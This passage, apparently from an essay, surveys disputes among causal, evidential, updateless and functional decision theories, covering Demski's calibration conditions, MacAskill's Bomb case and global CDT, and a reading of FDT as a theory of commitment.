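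Demski replies that nobody designs flaws into an agent on purpose, and that even agents who can't inspect their own minds should learn how they behave by watching themselves. He concedes that calibration is often unrealistic, because agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances and updating on evidence doesn't guarantee that they will correct this. He would give up calibration only if he could replace it with a theory of what agents can learn.

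Lewis seems right about advice. If a woman wrongly believes that she is a typical smoker, it would be odd to refuse to tell her whether to smoke. But if she follows good advice and does badly because her beliefs were false, her results are a poor reason to blame the theory.

### Agents who know that they may be imaginary

Observation calibration allows a predictor to deceive the agent it imagines. To predict what a follower of CDT would do with a full box, the predictor gives the imagined agent the belief that the box is full, although the box will be empty. Demski's other condition, *subjective-state calibration*, forbids this. It requires that whenever a problem gives a procedure a set of beliefs, even in a forecast, those beliefs match the true probabilities conditional on the beliefs having occurred.

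The transparent problem fails this test for a follower of CDT who takes both boxes. Demski repairs it by having the predictor imagine an agent who believes only that she sees what *appears* to be a full box, and who knows roughly how likely the box is to be real. This can change what CDT recommends. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes, a perfect predictor never fills the large one, so an apparently full box occurs only in the forecast. An accurately informed agent who saw one would know that she was imaginary. Leaving the small box would cause the predictor to fill the large one, so she should leave the small box if she cares about the real agent's winnings.

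If her policy is instead to leave the small box, she sees an apparently full box twice, once in the forecast and once in reality. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in either, she should leave the small box for the same reason as a possibly simulated agent in the opaque problem. So she has no reason to change her policy, whereas a follower of CDT who took both boxes would have one.

To apply this condition, we have to decide how an agent should divide its confidence among the places it might be, which halfers and thirders disagree about. Demski counts this as a disadvantage. The condition also requires agents to consider imagined scenes that have no effect on anything else. Suppose a predictor imagines someone in front of a full box and does nothing with the result. A calibrated agent would have to allow for being in that imagined scene, which might change what it should do. Under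 observation calibration, the scene makes no difference.

Demski thinks observation calibration is probably the more general condition, though he admits that the two may be equally general. We can treat nearly every problem that satisfies subjective-state calibration as one that satisfies observation calibration, but doing the reverse seems to limit what predictors can do. If we accept observation calibration and score procedures by their average results, UDT is optimal.

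But UDT has to know which problem it is optimising for. Suppose that in one problem, a predictor predicts how a procedure would respond to a full box under the full-box rule, and fines it $1,000 if it would leave the small box. Nobody in this problem ever actually sees a full box. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same kind of prediction but rewards a procedure that would leave the small box. Both problems are observation-calibrated, and no single procedure does best in both.

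A follower of UDT therefore needs a prior, which Demski considers a real drawback of the theory. One possible remedy is to include the prior in the decision-point along with the agent's current beliefs, but somebody still has to choose the prior.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called *Bomb*, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but she must pay $100 to take it.

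A predictor, now long dead, simulated the woman to forecast her choice. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the forecast was that she would take the right one, and left it empty if the forecast was that she would take the left one. Such forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. According to a note, the predictor forecast that she would take the right box, so the left box contains a bomb. The woman is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

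Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take the left box, because if her procedure returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks taking the left box violates a basic principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which requires an agent who is certain of each act's outcome to choose the act with the best outcome.

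The calculation in advance favours the left box. A policy of taking the right box always costs $100. A policy of taking the left box costs nothing unless the predictor errs, so if *D* is the value in dollars that the woman places on avoiding this death, its expected cost is *D*/10²⁴. It is therefore the better policy only if

*D* < $100 × 10²⁴ = $10²⁶.

If she values her life at $10 million, the expected cost of taking the left box is $10⁻¹⁷. Someone who would not accept any risk of death for any sum of money should prefer the right box, even in advance.

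One commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated woman sees a bomb. Whether she does matters in the same way as the choice between the full-box and empty-box rules. These are the expected costs if *D* is $10 million.

| Policy | Simulated woman sees a bomb | Simulated woman sees an empty left box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the left box | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Always take the right box | $100 | $100 |
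| Take the left box only if it is empty | Just under $100 | $10⁻²² |

If the simulated woman sees an empty box, the policy in the bottom row is best. A woman who follows it and sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT also recommends that she pay the $100. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulated woman sees a bomb.

In that version, it is extremely improbable but still consistent that someone who follows FDT meets a bomb. She would be right about what was in the box and how it got there, so the problem is observation-calibrated for her. A follower of CDT who takes the $100 in Soares's cosmic-ray case shows that the problem misdescribed her, but a follower of FDT who takes the left box burns to death without showing any such error. The defence that bad situations are inconsistent for FDT's followers would work only if the predictor never erred.

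Schwarz made a similar point in reply to a reader who claimed that nearly all the cases where FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible. The blackmailers in Schwarz's cases can make mistakes, and the man in Procreation can be wrong to believe that his father reasoned as he does. A follower of FDT can therefore be in these situations and do worse than a follower of CDT.

Demski defends FDT differently in the discussion of MacAskill's essay. He thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of getting agents into it, which he calls its *construction*, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the vast majority of cases, in which someone who would take the left box finds it empty. He compares critics of FDT to a gambler who accepted excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational.

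The comparison helps only up to a point, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the woman can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who owes a debt that nobody will collect. Demski could answer that she got such good odds only because she was someone who would take the left box. That explains why she would have wanted to be such a person, but MacAskill can accept it and still deny that she should take the left box.

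MacAskill also objects to judging choices by an earlier prior. Suppose someone thought she preferred avocado sandwiches, then tasted both kinds and found that she preferred hummus. MacAskill argues that judging the choice by her prior would require her to choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy in advance was to eat whichever sandwich she turned out to like, which lets her use what she has learned. Judging by the prior and judging by updated beliefs lead to different choices only when her response to an observation affects what happens in cases where she doesn't make that observation, as in Bomb.

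Another commenter thinks that a woman in this position has more likely been misinformed about the predictor. That possibility also affects what FDT recommends. If she values her life at $10 million, taking the left box is the better policy only if its risk of meeting a bomb is below one in 100,000. If her prior probability that the predictor merely tossed a coin were even one in 10,000, the risk would be one in 20,000, and FDT would recommend paying. Few real people could be confident enough for FDT to recommend the left box, though MacAskill is entitled to stipulate that the woman is.

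### Are acts and policies separate questions?

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions, CDT and EDT about which acts are right and UDT and FDT about which policies are best. MacAskill proposes *global CDT*, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected effects. He can therefore approve both of defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and of being someone who cooperates. Under global CDT, paying $100 in Bomb could likewise be the right act, while the better disposition is to take the left box.

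MacAskill compares this to the difference between what counts as winning at chess and advice that helps people win. Checkmate determines who has won, but a beginner does better with rules such as not bringing the queen out early. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best procedure to follow, so they shouldn't present FDT as a rival to theories that judge acts. He adds that the best procedure depends on what the world is like, and that for humans it would mostly be rules of thumb.

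Demski rejects this proposed compromise for several reasons, one of which comes from his definition of a decision problem. He says that once we score whole procedures by their average results, the disagreement is no longer about which question to ask, because leaving the small box earns more. A supporter of global CDT would presumably answer that this scoring method assumes that policies are what matter.

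He also argues that the levels can't be separated, since the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should choose the best acts. Followers of CDT or EDT who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT, whereas a follower of FDT would keep it. Global CDT can even be used to evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input. By that standard the best output in Bomb is "left", although global CDT also implies that taking the left box is the wrong act.

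Dynamic versions of the dispute, in which an agent makes several choices, challenge the same separation. People often defend taking both boxes on the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act it knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which causal decision theory sometimes violates. A causal decision theorist could reply that an agent only ever chooses the next act in a sequence.

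Demski's main reason is that he thinks an agent's decisions should share a purpose, as the parts of an animal's body do. As a possible test, he suggests that an agent is in conflict with itself if some other way of choosing would be better by the standards of at least one decision-point and worse by the standards of none.

This test doesn't always favour UDT. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, the agent who has lost the toss cares only about money in the world where she lost. Paying Omega makes things worse by her standards, however much it would help in the other world, so refusing passes the test. Demski accepts this and suggests treating the outcome of the toss as something that bears on what the agent should value, like an uncertain moral fact. The agent should respond fully to what she learns, as CDT and EDT recommend, if every fact counts in this way, and should follow UDT if none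 does. He says he hasn't worked out the details, but on this account the choice between the theories depends partly on what the agent cares about.

Schwarz would build a successful agent by giving it CDT and suitable desires. Under CDT, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation hardly ever arises. A reader objects that this confuses goals with strategies. If we can repair any bad recommendation by changing what the agent wants, we can no longer compare decision theories.

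### Keeping a promise that nobody made

Some people sympathetic to FDT suggest that it is a theory of commitment rather than of rational choice. Almost everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to refuse blackmail if you can do so before the blackmailer makes his forecast. So you might make one general commitment now, to act in every later case as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. You would then behave much as a follower of FDT does. In front of the bomb, you would take the left box out of loyalty to your earlier self, while admitting that paying $100 would be the rational choice.

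Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* gives nearly the same advice, that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. But Meacham's theory evaluates acts, so it implies that taking the left box is rational. The commitment reading doesn't imply this, so causal decision theorists may find it easier to accept.

It is unclear how far the commitment should reach. A follower of CDT has a reason to bind herself only before the prediction is made, and the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If she made no commitment before the prediction, making one now can't remove the bomb. To cover this case, the commitment has to include whatever she *would* have promised if she had thought of it in time. It then amounts to UDT, and a causal decision theorist can object to it for the same reasons she objects to UDT.

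People may also be unable to bind themselves so firmly, but Soares thinks they can act as though they had. He compares this to keeping a New Year's resolution, which he treats as a prisoner's dilemma between a person's present and future selves. Someone who breaks her diet today can't expect her later selves to keep it, since they will reason much as she does. A follower of FDT therefore keeps to the diet, while a follower of CDT gives up. The example is a little unfair to CDT, because breaking a diet can also *cause* later lapses, through habit or discouragement.

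Two commenters on MacAskill's essay discuss a woman in Bomb who cares only about herself and not about any simulation of her. One says that before she opened her eyes, she would have preferred to commit to taking the left box. The other, who is otherwise sympathetic to UDT, replies that she made no such commitment and that, given her values, paying the $100 is rational. This second commenter can't see how to answer her unless something is wrong with being selfish in that way.
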